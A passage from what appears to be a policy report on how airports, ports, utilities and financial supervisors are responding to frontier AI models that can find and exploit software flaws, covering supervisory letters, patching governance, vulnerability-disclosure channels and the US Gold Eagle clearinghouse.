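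*Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk*, from the US research institute CSIS, gives a much larger figure. It cites a 2019 study whose most extreme scenario has malware spreading from ship to ship, infecting 15 Asian ports and costing the world economy about $110 billion. The regional losses that CSIS lists add up to only about $28 billion, so they cannot cover the same costs as the total. The scenario's sequence of failures is more useful than its cost estimate, because the ports disconnect themselves to stop the infection and their paper processes then can't handle the work.

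### The airports' letter

The clearest public response from a transport body is ACI EUROPE's *Open Letter on the Emergence of “Mythos”-Class AI Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated 26 May and signed by the association's director general, Olivier Jankovec. ACI EUROPE represents Europe's airports. It argues that models able to find, combine and exploit flaws on their own are a significant change for airports, which already face persistent cyber threats and hybrid warfare. Because an airport depends on airlines, ground handlers, industrial systems, cloud services and many software companies, a weakness in any of them can spread well beyond one organisation. ACI EUROPE therefore wants its suppliers and service providers to act "without delay". It expects them to:

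- expose fewer systems to attack;
- strengthen identity checks, divide networks into separate parts and adopt zero trust, under which no user or device gets access merely because it is already on the network;
- rank vulnerabilities by risk, using the formula below;
- meet the aims of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as early as possible, with fast and fully transparent processes for disclosing and fixing flaws, repairs in order of risk, an up-to-date SBOM and automated security testing;
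- use Mythos-class tools, where possible, to find and fix flaws in all future products and in those already in use;
- be able to withstand an attack and recover from it.

The letter dates the Cyber Resilience Act to September 2027, although the act as adopted sets December 2027 for most of its duties. It closes by expressing confidence that airports can adapt if everyone cooperates. The formula for ranking flaws is:

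risk = severity + exploit prediction + exposure + business impact

Severity is the flaw's CVE score. For exploit prediction, ACI EUROPE suggests EPSS, a public system that estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Exposure includes whether an attacker can reach the system from the internet. Business impact is the harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the airport's data and services.

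This is a clear improvement on ranking by severity alone, but the letter gives no scales or weights. Severity runs from 0 to 10 and EPSS from 0 to 1, so if an airport added them, the prediction would barely affect the total. Adding can also rank flaws in the wrong order when all four parts use the same scale. For example, a flaw in a fully isolated baggage controller might score 10 for severity, 8 for prediction, 0 for exposure and 10 for impact, a total of 28. A flaw in an online check-in page might score 6, 7, 10 and 4, a total of 27. The formula puts the baggage controller first even though no outsider can reach it. Nozomi's advice to ask about reachability first would avoid this.

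EPSS may also lag behind current attacks, since it is trained on past ones and AI is changing which flaws are worth exploiting. The examples of business impact come from office computing, so an airport should consider physical safety too. A flaw that could injure someone by starting a baggage belt at the wrong moment matters even if no data leaks and no flight is late.

An airport could check whether a supplier meets some of the demands, such as those on the SBOM and the time taken to fix a reported flaw. Others, such as "robust" recovery, are too vague to check. The letter is also not binding in itself, so a supplier can ignore it without breaching a contract. None of its demands apply to the AI companies.

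### What other sectors have said

WaterISAC reacted sooner, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), it told utilities to expect existing threats to arrive faster and in greater numbers, rather than a new kind of attack. It saw a notable risk for water and pipelines because of their old OT, though it passed on reports that power, telecoms and finance were the most exposed. In June, its *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) advised utilities not to treat that release as an emergency in itself, but to prepare for attackers to exploit flaws sooner after publication. Both notes are short and rely on other people's analysis.

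In *Cybersecurity central to industry’s digital transformation*, Thome (2026) quotes Kim Macaulay, information chief of the airlines' trade body, IATA, who says that aviation "must move from prevention to resilience" and keep flying through an attack or resume quickly. The article recommends learning from banks. It describes how AI helps attackers with phishing, impersonation and reconnaissance, but does not discuss models that find unknown flaws.

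The FAA, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) all have rules or plans for cyber security, but none appears to have published an assessment of Mythos-class models. In finance, the ESRB, the IMF, the BIS and the Bank of England have published reports on how a flaw could become a crisis. The nearest equivalents in transport are a one-page letter and a 2019 port scenario that predates these models.

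Security vendors have filled the gap with surveys, whose figures need careful reading. Cydome reports that attacks on the equipment connecting ships to the internet rose by 800% in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Maritime cyberattacks doubled in 2025, report finds* (2026) has a much lower figure in its headline, and the Coast Guard counted only 17% more reported incidents. These numbers can all be correct, because a vendor may count an automated probe blocked by a firewall as an attack, while a port would rarely report it as an incident. The Coast Guard's figure is the most relevant for an operator estimating its chance of disruption, though victims may not report everything.

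Official summaries can also mislead. Murray writes in an article for the Coast Guard that 97% of organisations reported an AI-related security incident. This is hard to believe, and is probably a misstatement of IBM's 2025 finding that 97% of organisations with such an incident lacked proper controls on access to their AI.

### Rules, money and testing

European aviation has binding security rules. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that EASA's Part-IS, in effect since February 2026, rests on two EU regulations. Eliran Almog, who runs an aviation security company, says in NBAA's *Expert IDs Business Aviation Cybercrime Vulnerabilities* (2026) that Part-IS makes the operator responsible for managing a flaw even when only the manufacturer can remove it. His company found a hidden way into one aircraft's cabin management software. The operator could not rewrite the software,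 but it had to report the flaw to the manufacturer and could control who used the cabin Wi-Fi.

In the United States, TSA introduced security measures for aviation in 2023. The security vendor NeuralTrust says they require airports to separate sensitive networks, control access, monitor for intruders and plan patching by risk. The FAA's cyber security profile for airports is voluntary. In its July report, GAO found that TSA was still working from a 2018 plan that does not define each office's responsibilities. The FAA had fully met three of its seven objectives for protecting its own networks. The FAA replaced its strategy in March, and both agencies' parent departments accepted GAO's recommendations.

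Ports are at an earlier stage. A US Coast Guard rule that took effect in July 2025 imposes binding cyber security duties on ports, so CSIS's statement that governments impose none is out of date for the United States. Regulated ports must already report incidents, and they have until 16 July 2027 to assess their systems and submit a security plan. That deadline is more than 15 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The IMO requires shipping companies to include cyber risk in their safety management, and the EU's NIS2 directive also covers them. Cyprus Mail reports that design rules apply to ships ordered since July 2024, but the first of these are only now reaching their owners, and older ships will sail for decades.

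Electricity is closer to finance in that it has mandatory standards. In North America, these cover access, malware, incident response and suppliers, and NERC enforces them (Ball, 2025). A recent update extends basic requirements to less critical sites for the first time, according to T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For*.

Testing is harder outside finance. EU law requires the most important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems. Operators would not want to do that to a working turbine or railway signal, so they need a test plant or a planned shutdown, and many have neither. The Coast Guard carried out 42 cyber missions across the whole US maritime sector in 2025, seven of them against networks defended by AI tools. One well-configured tool detected the simulated attack within 30 seconds, while badly configured ones detected nothing.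 Seven missions are a small sample, but they do test whether the tools detect attacks.

Money is the hardest problem for small operators. A large bank can pay for security out of its profits, but regulators limit what a water company may charge, and CSIS describes small ports that lack both funds and specialists. The EPA tried to make US water utilities adopt basic cyber security measures, but withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Only about 420 of about 53,000 community water systems belong to WaterISAC, the water sector's group for sharing security information, and those members are probably among the larger utilities. Anyone can read the notes on Mythos and Fable, but a town with two water engineers and no security staff may not know that the notes exist.

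## What have financial supervisors told firms to do?

Crisanto and colleagues compare the letters, guidance and public statements about Mythos-class models that authorities in at least eleven jurisdictions had issued by September. An international bank receives official advice from every country where it does business, while a town's water utility may never receive any. Singapore's financial regulator was among the first to respond. In April it told banks to strengthen their defences and patch promptly, according to Retail Banker International.

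The authorities in the comparison gave much the same advice. They said boards should take charge, and firms should repair flaws faster, check their suppliers and prepare to keep working after a break-in. They told firms to meet the existing rules on operational resilience faster, and none wrote separate rules for AI-driven attacks.

### How binding the instructions are

On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI. According to a footnote, it is "not intended to introduce new expectations", so a bank can breach only the resilience rules behind it, not the statement itself. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) calls the statement a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret those rules. After an attack, a supervisor could ask why a bank had ignored the statement. Another law firm,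 Linklaters (2026), expects regulators to use existing rules to hold senior managers accountable for their preparations.

The European Central Bank (ECB) made a firmer demand on 7 July in a letter to the chief executives of the euro area's most significant banks, which it supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told them to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The legal basis is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the 2022 EU regulation on how financial firms manage technology risk. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect. That seems right, because a supervisor can check whether a bank submitted its plan and followed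 it.

*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that US federal regulators had set no formal expectations by 29 May. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman addressed the subject in a speech and in testimony to Congress, but her requests were mainly to other supervisors. New York's financial regulator did issue guidance for periods of heightened cyber threat, including the release of a much stronger model. US security agencies, not bank supervisors, issued the December statement on encryption.

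The table compares the main documents. Crisanto and colleagues are the source for the Australian, Canadian, Hong Kong, Japanese and US entries.

| Authority | Document (2026) | Main request | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, FCA and Treasury (UK) | Joint statement, 15 May | Act on governance, flaws, suppliers, protection and recovery | No new expectations; existing rules apply |
| ECB | Letter to chief executives, 7 July | Submit an action plan by 31 October | Supervisory demand based on DORA |
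| ESRB (EU) | Warning, published 7 July | Build up the EU's own capacity and expertise | Not binding |
| APRA (Australia) | Industry letter, 30 April; speech, 24 June | Respond to the threat more urgently | Existing rules apply |
| ASIC (Australia) | Open letter, 8 May | Strengthen basic security now | Existing rules apply |
| HKMA (Hong Kong) | Circular, June | Review defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed | Supervisory reminder |
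| FSA and Bank of Japan | Joint request | Take short-term measures against the changing threat | Formal request |
| NYDFS (New York) | Guidance | Expose fewer systems; improve detection and recovery | Guidance |
| OSFI (Canada) | Two technology risk bulletins | Give boards timely information about faster threats | Guidance |
| Federal Reserve (US) | Speech, 1 May; testimony, 4 June | Supervisors should keep up with the technology and talk to banks of all sizes | None for firms |
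| Financial Stability Board chair | Letter to the G20, August | Governments should support safe model release; firms should prepare to recover | Not binding |

### What boards have to decide

Technicians can't patch quickly if they have to wait weeks for money or for permission to interrupt a service. The UK authorities want boards and senior managers to understand frontier AI well enough to set the firm's direction. They also want spending to reflect the threat, including the risk from systems that vendors no longer support, and suggest that firms check their insurance.

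The ECB asks for similar decisions but gives more detail. It says managers should judge whether they have enough staff, tools and money for faster patching, and revisit how much risk the bank is formally willing to accept. Buch also suggests that banks consider their lending policies, presumably because a borrower badly damaged by an attack may be unable to repay. In Australia, APRA and ASIC met with the industry and in August published a checklist for boards and executives.

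According to Financial News, UK regulators said on 19 November that they expect boards to seek assurance that security controls will work during an incident, and not only that they are well designed. Supervisors can check this more easily than whether a board "understands" AI. For example, a board that has approved a backup policy could ask to see engineers rebuild a payment system from the backups, which might reveal problems that the board couldn't find by reading the policy.

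### How much faster firms should patch

The UK authorities expect firms to rank and repair flaws more quickly, more often and in greater numbers, using automation where it helps. The ECB says banks should start with equipment at the edge of the network, then move to cloud and internal systems, especially critical systems and security tools. It had earlier asked banks to use their existing AI tools to look for minor flaws too, which is sensible because these models are good at combining them.

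In November the UK regulators asked firms to replace periodic patching with what they call exposure management. A firm doing this would continuously monitor its systems for any weakness an attacker could use, whether a software flaw or a wrong setting, starting with the systems that face the internet and working inwards. The regulators allow firms to use AI for this but warn that a model may give different answers when it checks the same system twice. One clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

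Neither the ECB's letter nor the UK joint statement sets a maximum number of days for installing a patch. CMORG, a group of UK authorities and firms, comes closest in its voluntary guidance from June, where it expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but it could push banks to install patches before testing them. Without one, a bank and its supervisor may disagree about whether ten days is fast enough and not discover this until after an attack.

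### Who answers for a supplier's flaws

A bank usually can't repair software it bought. The UK authorities still expect firms to manage the risk from suppliers and open-source code, which means knowing which outside programs and libraries they use and being ready to fix many flaws at once. The ECB holds banks "fully accountable" for technology services they outsource. It wants them to find out whether suppliers can cope with faster disclosure and patching, and to include terms for urgent repairs in their contracts. APRA also worries that a foreign government's decisions could cut off an AI service a bank depends on.

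Supervisors have put most of the pressure to fix flaws faster on banks, although suppliers can save more time. In a hypothetical case, a supplier takes 30 days to release a patch for a publicly known flaw. A bank that cuts its installation time from 14 days to 3 reduces its total exposure from 44 days to 33. If the supplier took 10 days instead of 30, every customer would save 20 days without changing anything.

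Banks have also asked supervisors to put pressure on other organisations. AFME, a lobby group for banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, wrote to the ECB on 26 May. In *Frontier AI* (2026), it asked the ECB to use its influence over critical suppliers and market infrastructure, and to work through other regulators to press for repairs in energy, telecoms, water and transport. It also wanted more assurance that the ECB's own platforms are secure, since supervisors store much sensitive information about banks. This request is reasonable, because banks have to send the ECB their data whether or not they trust its security.

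Complaints about suppliers had become sharper by December. On 3 December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities had been hearing calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by big technology companies. The phrase "quick and dirty" suggests impatience with letters and action plans. Supervisors can make a bank ask its supplier for a faster patch, but in most cases they can't make the supplier write one, because their direct powers cover only some suppliers.

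While it waits, a bank can isolate the affected system or switch to another product. The ECB expects extra protection around old systems that a bank can't yet replace. The bank first has to know where the software is, so an SBOM is worth having even for code it can never change.

### Containing an attack and recovering from it

The ECB tells banks to assume that an intruder will get through the outer defences, possibly with a zero-day. It says they should divide their networks into small separate parts, adopt zero trust and keep logs that would reveal an intrusion. Hong Kong's regulator, the HKMA, expects breaches to become more likely and is developing a new test of how well banks respond and recover.

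The ECB also says banks should rehearse harder scenarios than before: very fast attacks, a zero-day that affects many systems, destructive malware and the loss of a cloud provider.

For recovery, the UK joint statement refers firms to practices the regulators published in October 2025. UK firms must already set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption they could allow before it caused intolerable harm. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) explains that the most mature firms consider the value and volume of what a disruption affects, as well as how long it lasts. For example, a one-hour failure on the day most people are paid may do more harm than a longer one on a quiet night.

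The Bank of England will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise coordinating their response to several cyber incidents at once. No bank can test this alone, because even a bank that recovers fully may be unable to pay customers of a bank that has not.

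### The Financial Stability Board's letter

Most of the letters cover what firms do inside their own networks. Andrew Bailey's August letter to the G20 also covers the models themselves. The FSB (2026) published it before finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September.

Bailey began by saying that the conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and inflation. He warned that a disorderly fall in markets could spread across borders. He saw weaknesses in government debt, private credit and the high prices of assets, especially those related to AI. Investors were also borrowing more to buy bonds and shares, which could make a fall worse.

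He then turned to frontier AI, whose growing autonomy and skill he said had complicated these risks. His most immediate concern was cyber risk. According to the FSB's summary, he warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole market. He made separate requests of governments and firms:

- Governments should, as a priority, take "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment", and do so worldwide.
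- Financial firms should have strong arrangements for responding to attacks and recovering from them, and should make sure that critical technology suppliers and other shared services are resilient.

The FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate. It coordinates the work of national authorities and cannot bind governments, banks or AI companies.

The request to governments is important because it covers the attackers' models, which banks can't influence. But "appropriate steps" could mean anything from a voluntary test to a licence, so ministers could agree with Bailey and do very little. He had been more specific in a July speech, when he called for closer international coordination on testing frontier models before release.

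### Why supervisors wrote no new rules for AI

Supervisors argue that the necessary controls are already familiar. Attackers still exploit unpatched software and weak log-ins, so a bank needs good patching and access controls whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. International standards already cover much of this. The Basel Committee's 2021 principles for banks include patching and resilience testing, and guidance for payment and settlement systems dates from 2016. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that supervisors can build on existing standards.

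General rules also last longer. A rule about Mythos-class models would have needed revision within months, while a duty to fix serious flaws promptly still applies when a better model appears. Buch similarly calls the change a long-term shift that is not tied to any one tool.

Letters are also quick to issue. The UK joint statement came out less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In November the UK regulators proposed broader cyber guidance. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) describes this guidance as a clarification of existing rules. Firms can comment on it until 26 February 2027, more than ten months after Anthropic's announcement. New legislation would probably take even longer. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that "our response shouldn't always be more rules".

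Many banks were not meeting the old expectations, so asking them to meet the same standard faster may achieve little. The ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). In the letter, Buch also tells banks to deal with problems that supervisors found in earlier inspections and in a 2024 stress test.

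The 92% figure is still a better reason to enforce existing rules than to write new ones, because a new rule would give the same overstretched teams another document to comply with. Germany's regulator, BaFin, is taking a more practical approach by setting up a division for targeted technology inspections. These take far less time than a full review and could quickly show whether a bank has sped up.

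Existing rules leave gaps. Crisanto and colleagues want targeted additions for firms that run their own AI agents, such as a list of the agents in use and a reliable way to stop them. These additions would not affect an attacker's model or a software maker that is slow to fix vulnerabilities.

### Fast patches and stable services

Faulty patches can cause outages, so banks usually require staff to test and document each change and get approval before making it. Each of these steps now gives attackers more time to exploit the unpatched flaw.

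The UK authorities recognise the conflict and ask firms to patch faster while reducing the operational risk of patching. The ECB wants firms to have a quick process for emergency changes and to prioritise the most exposed and critical systems. In November the UK regulators also encouraged hot patching, which means installing patches automatically without interrupting the service. Hot patching is the best option where it works, but many older systems have to restart, and automatic installation can spread a faulty patch as quickly as a working one.

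Banks therefore want supervisors to accept more planned downtime. AFME asked the ECB to let firms adjust their limits on service interruptions when they need to patch. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, which argues that supervisors should see planned downtime as evidence of responsible security, not as an operational failure.

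The banks have a good case here. Suppose one bank closes its payment app for an hour every Sunday at 3 a.m. to install patches, and another skips these closures but suffers a two-day outage after an attack. Over the year, the first bank's app is down for 52 hours and the second's for 48. If a supervisor counted only hours, the first bank would look worse. Counting the value and volume of lost payments, as the most mature UK firms do, would correctly rank the first bank higher.

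In her reply, Buch tells banks to review their tolerance thresholds, including those affected by more frequent patching, but she doesn't say how much extra downtime the ECB would accept. A cautious manager might still delay a patch, because an outage caused by the patch would be obvious immediately and easy to blame on someone, while waiting might do no harm.

AFME also asked the ECB to cancel an annual technology questionnaire and to delay inspections and simulated attacks on banks' live systems, because all three take up the time of the specialists who do the repairs. Six weeks later the ECB moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. Buch announced no general delay to the simulated attacks. Postponing a questionnaire does little harm, but delaying the simulated attacks would remove some of the best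 evidence of whether the repairs had worked.

AFME also wanted supervisors to communicate their greater flexibility privately, because a public announcement could damage confidence. The concern is reasonable, since depositors might misread news that their bank may now take its systems offline more often. But if supervisors change the limits privately, customers and other banks can't tell whether a supervisor has allowed sensible maintenance or excused poor service.

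### What small firms can manage

A small bank may use the same encryption library as a large one and need the same patch on the same day, but have far fewer staff. Supervisors say their demands are proportionate, meaning they depend on a firm's size, complexity and risk. ASIC says this explicitly, and the Federal Reserve wants banks to have flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suit them. The ECB sent its letter only to significant banks, so smaller ones did not have to write an action plan for it.

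Proportionate rules can spare a small bank paperwork and elaborate tests, but they don't give it more time before an attack. Crisanto and colleagues accept that every institution faces the faster threat and needs a sound minimum level of resilience. The UK's recovery practices come mainly from large, complex firms, so a small bank must work out which ones it can copy. It would probably benefit more from a supplier that patches quickly for all its customers than from another supervisory letter to its board.

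### Early signs of whether firms have acted

The instructions have at least caught managers' attention. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Patching and vulnerability management had gained the most management attention of any security area, at 64% of respondents. The survey does not show that firms are patching any faster.

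Attacks have continued to rise. In October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, 52% more than at the previous peak in May 2025. In November the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa said that hackers had stolen about €100 million (Seers, 2026, *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*). Firms had received the supervisors' advice only months earlier, and it is unclear how many of the attacks used AI, so neither the count nor the theft is evidence that the advice failed.

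The ECB's review of the action plans should be more informative. The ECB was examining the plans in early December, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026), and has promised to share its general conclusions with the banks. The most useful figure it could collect is the number of days each bank took to install critical patches before and after the July letter.

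## What information do firms receive about these models and the flaws they find?

Supervisors want banks to repair flaws within days, but banks must first know about them. Banks learn about most flaws from AI developers, public testers, software suppliers, government catalogues and other firms in their sector. These sources differ in how soon and how fully they report flaws.

### What developers and public testers publish

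When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. Some developers also publish risk reports explaining what harm their models could do and why they consider their precautions adequate. Both are public. OpenAI's figure for how often Astra refuses harmful requests in tests, for example, gives a security team a rough idea of how hard it would be for an attacker to misuse the model. But a system card normally comes out with the model, which leaves firms no time to prepare. The developer also chooses the tests and decides how much to reveal about dangerous abilities.

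Public evaluations come from testers who aren't selling the model. Going by the dates Crisanto and colleagues give, the UK's AISI published its results on Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after the model was announced, and on GPT-5.5 a week after its release. This is quick enough to help a bank plan its spending, but the model is already in use by then. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones may be the most useful result for planning, because it gives firms some idea of when a capability will spread.

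Developers can also see how people misuse their models. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic matched 13,873 actions to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The attackers' most common aim was to weaken security controls so that defenders wouldn't notice the attack. A bank can respond by testing whether its staff would notice if someone switched off monitoring on a server. However, the study was published only after the period it covers, the year to March 2026. The catalogue also has no category for some of the most dangerous behaviour, such as an AI agent running a whole attack or choosing its own targets.

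### Notices about particular flaws

To fix a flaw, a firm needs to know which product is affected and what to do. It usually learns this from the supplier's advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and comes with the patch. In the wolfSSL case, the advisory was useful to a bank that used the library directly, but a port operator whose router contained wolfSSL might not have known that the advisory applied to it.

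Advisories can arrive too late or in overwhelming numbers. In March the security company Mandiant said that patches lagged behind exploits by seven days on average, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft's July release fixed a record 570 CVEs, according to a headline listed in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026). Spending only ten minutes on each one to check whether it affected a bank would take a specialist 95 hours.

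Firms can use the CVE catalogue instead of following every supplier separately, but an entry doesn't show whether the flawed code is reachable in a particular bank's network. Some flaws never get an entry. Anthropic notes that open-source developers sometimes release a fix without an advisory, so a firm that patches only in response to CVEs would miss it.

The catalogue also depends on public money and staff. According to a post on home.social's *#cisa* page, a funding gap nearly stopped the CVE programme in April 2025 before the US government provided an emergency extension. The same post reports that NIST, the US standards institute, will now add its own analysis to a much narrower set of flaws. Firms that relied on that analysis to match flaws to products will have to do more of it themselves or pay a vendor.

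CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is shorter and more urgent. Muncaster reports that it has over 1,600 entries, with deadlines for federal agencies. Banks and ports can use it to decide what to patch first, but CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have used it and an investigator has noticed. The list is therefore little help against zero-days or exploits built within hours of a patch's release.

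Firms can also report flaws themselves. A port engineer who finds a flaw in a crane controller can report it through CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which accepts anonymous reports. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes what happens when Idaho National Laboratory handles a case for CISA. An analyst checks that the flaw is new, puts the finder in touch with the manufacturer and asks the manufacturer to confirm the flaw. If necessary, a laboratory tests how much damage it could do. This process could help a small port that has no influence over a large equipment maker, but the maker still has to write the patch.

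### Sharing within a sector

In an ISAC, member firms warn each other about attacks, suspicious addresses and weaknesses. A warning from another bank can be more useful than a public notice, because it describes an attack on similar systems and may arrive before the victim goes public. Finance, aviation and shipping all have such groups, but most of the warnings are for members only, so outsiders can't easily judge their quality. Small operators often don't belong to an ISAC, and most US water utilities aren't members of WaterISAC.

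The UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) brings together authorities and financial firms, and is co-chaired by a director from the Bank of England and one from the trade body UK Finance. Crisanto and colleagues report that it aims to include at least four wholesale banks, four retail banks, four market infrastructures and two insurers, along with the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC. In June its AI taskforce published a webinar and voluntary guidance on frontier AI, covering governance, protection, fast response and how firms can support each other. With the guidance, a mid-sized bank can plan on the same assumption as its competitors and regulators, that repair times will shrink to days or hours. The guidance doesn't specify which flaws to repair, and a bank without a seat in the group misses the discussions behind it.

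Three Asian financial centres have set up groups for this threat in particular:

- In Singapore, the Monetary Authority and the Association of Banks share ways to use AI for security and are writing guidance on detecting and responding to attacks.
- Hong Kong's Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks brings together public and private experts to exchange threat intelligence quickly.
- Japan's working group includes banks, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank, and aims to give them a common understanding of the threat.

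Crisanto and colleagues describe the aims of these groups but give no results. The Japanese group has the most promising membership because it includes technology firms, which can explain, and sometimes fix, flaws that banks can only report. None of the three groups is for ports or power companies.

Australia's banking regulator, APRA, has urged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learn with their peers. This would help a mid-sized bank that runs the same software as a large one. But the large bank has to trust that its warning won't leak, and it may have promised the software's maker to keep the flaw secret.

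### Gold Eagle

The US government wants to coordinate the search for flaws across sectors. On 2 June President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, in Executive Order 14409 (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026). The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (White House, 2026). It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm which reported flaws are real, and tell defenders which ones to fix first.

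Reports enter through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs for the government. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports, which then go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center. Analysts there can contact the affected software's maker and arrange coordinated disclosure. CISA and the Treasury released the software for handling large numbers of reports in mid-August, a month after the launch (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes and that a firm under attack should still use the usual incident-reporting channels.

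The Treasury manages the programme, and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency among the other officials involved. The private participants are mostly unknown. The White House mentioned only open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies, but Anthropic has said it will take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that a senior official told reporters the work would use closed models, including Mythos.

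Taking part is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists what the government had not explained at the launch, including who would run daily operations and how they would protect sensitive data. CISA has since said it helps run the clearinghouse, but many details are still missing.

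Some critics think the Gold Eagle programme is unnecessary. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well and that Congress had given the government's role to CISA. He would rather restore the staff and partnerships that CISA has lost. Three industry projects already overlap with Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure for open-source software, the security vendor Chainguard runs Athena with partners such as JPMorganChase, and IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell.

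Others doubt that it can handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and helped to write the international standards on disclosure, warns that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also points out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, because researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She adds in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a central office can't set one order of repair that suits a bank, a hospital and a federal agency, because the right order depends on how each uses the software.

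Security specialists quoted by Muncaster say most organisations already have more repairs than they can manage. Better coordination doesn't give a bank more engineers or a port more hours in which to stop its cranes, but removing duplicate and false reports would save time for the open-source developers who have to read them.

Firms may also hesitate to take part. A bank that reports a flaw it hasn't fixed creates a record that a regulator or a claimant's lawyer might use later, as a lawyer points out in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advises firms to check whether the act covers what they plan to share, and to look for protection in contracts if it doesn't.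 In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, says he wants clearer protection for firms that report voluntarily.

Supporters think small organisations have the most to gain. National Law Review welcomes the order's promise of AI tools and patching support for community banks, and sees the Treasury's leadership as a way to keep the financial sector involved. Bob Costello, a former CISA official, expects better sharing to help towns and other small operators that can't search for flaws themselves. A short warning that names a product and the action to take would be most valuable to them. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, calls this an important role for the government. But the published material explains how to submit reports in much more detail than how a small bank or port would receive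 warnings.

There appear to be no published results from Gold Eagle between August and December. The government hasn't said how many reports it has received, how many flaws it has confirmed or how quickly anyone has patched them. Moussouris had recommended measuring repair rates and patching times from the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

### The channels compared

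| Channel | Sender | Recipients | Timing | Contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | AI developers | Anyone | System cards usually at release; risk reports vary | Abilities, tests, safeguards | Current misuse; effect on a given firm |
| Public evaluations | AISI and similar bodies | Anyone | About a week after release for two spring models | Results on standard tests | Firms' own networks and defenders |
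| Supplier advisories | Software makers | Customers or the public | Usually with the patch | Affected versions and the fix | Quiet fixes; components inside other products |
| CVE catalogue | Makers, researchers and other authorised bodies | Anyone | At or after disclosure | Identifier, description, usually a score | Undisclosed flaws; local exposure |
| Known exploited list | CISA | Anyone | After confirmed exploitation | Flaws to fix urgently | Attacks that nobody has noticed |
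| ISACs | Member firms and staff | Mainly members | Hours to weeks | Attack warnings and advice | Anything members keep back |
| CMORG guidance | UK authorities and firms | UK financial firms | June 2026 | Planning assumptions and good practice | Specific flaws |
| Asian task forces | Authorities, banks and other experts | Participants; some wider guidance | Continuing | Threat intelligence and guidance | Published results |
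| Gold Eagle | US agencies and partners | Software makers and defenders | Unclear | Confirmed and ranked flaws | Participants, response times, results |

### What a bank or port still can't find out

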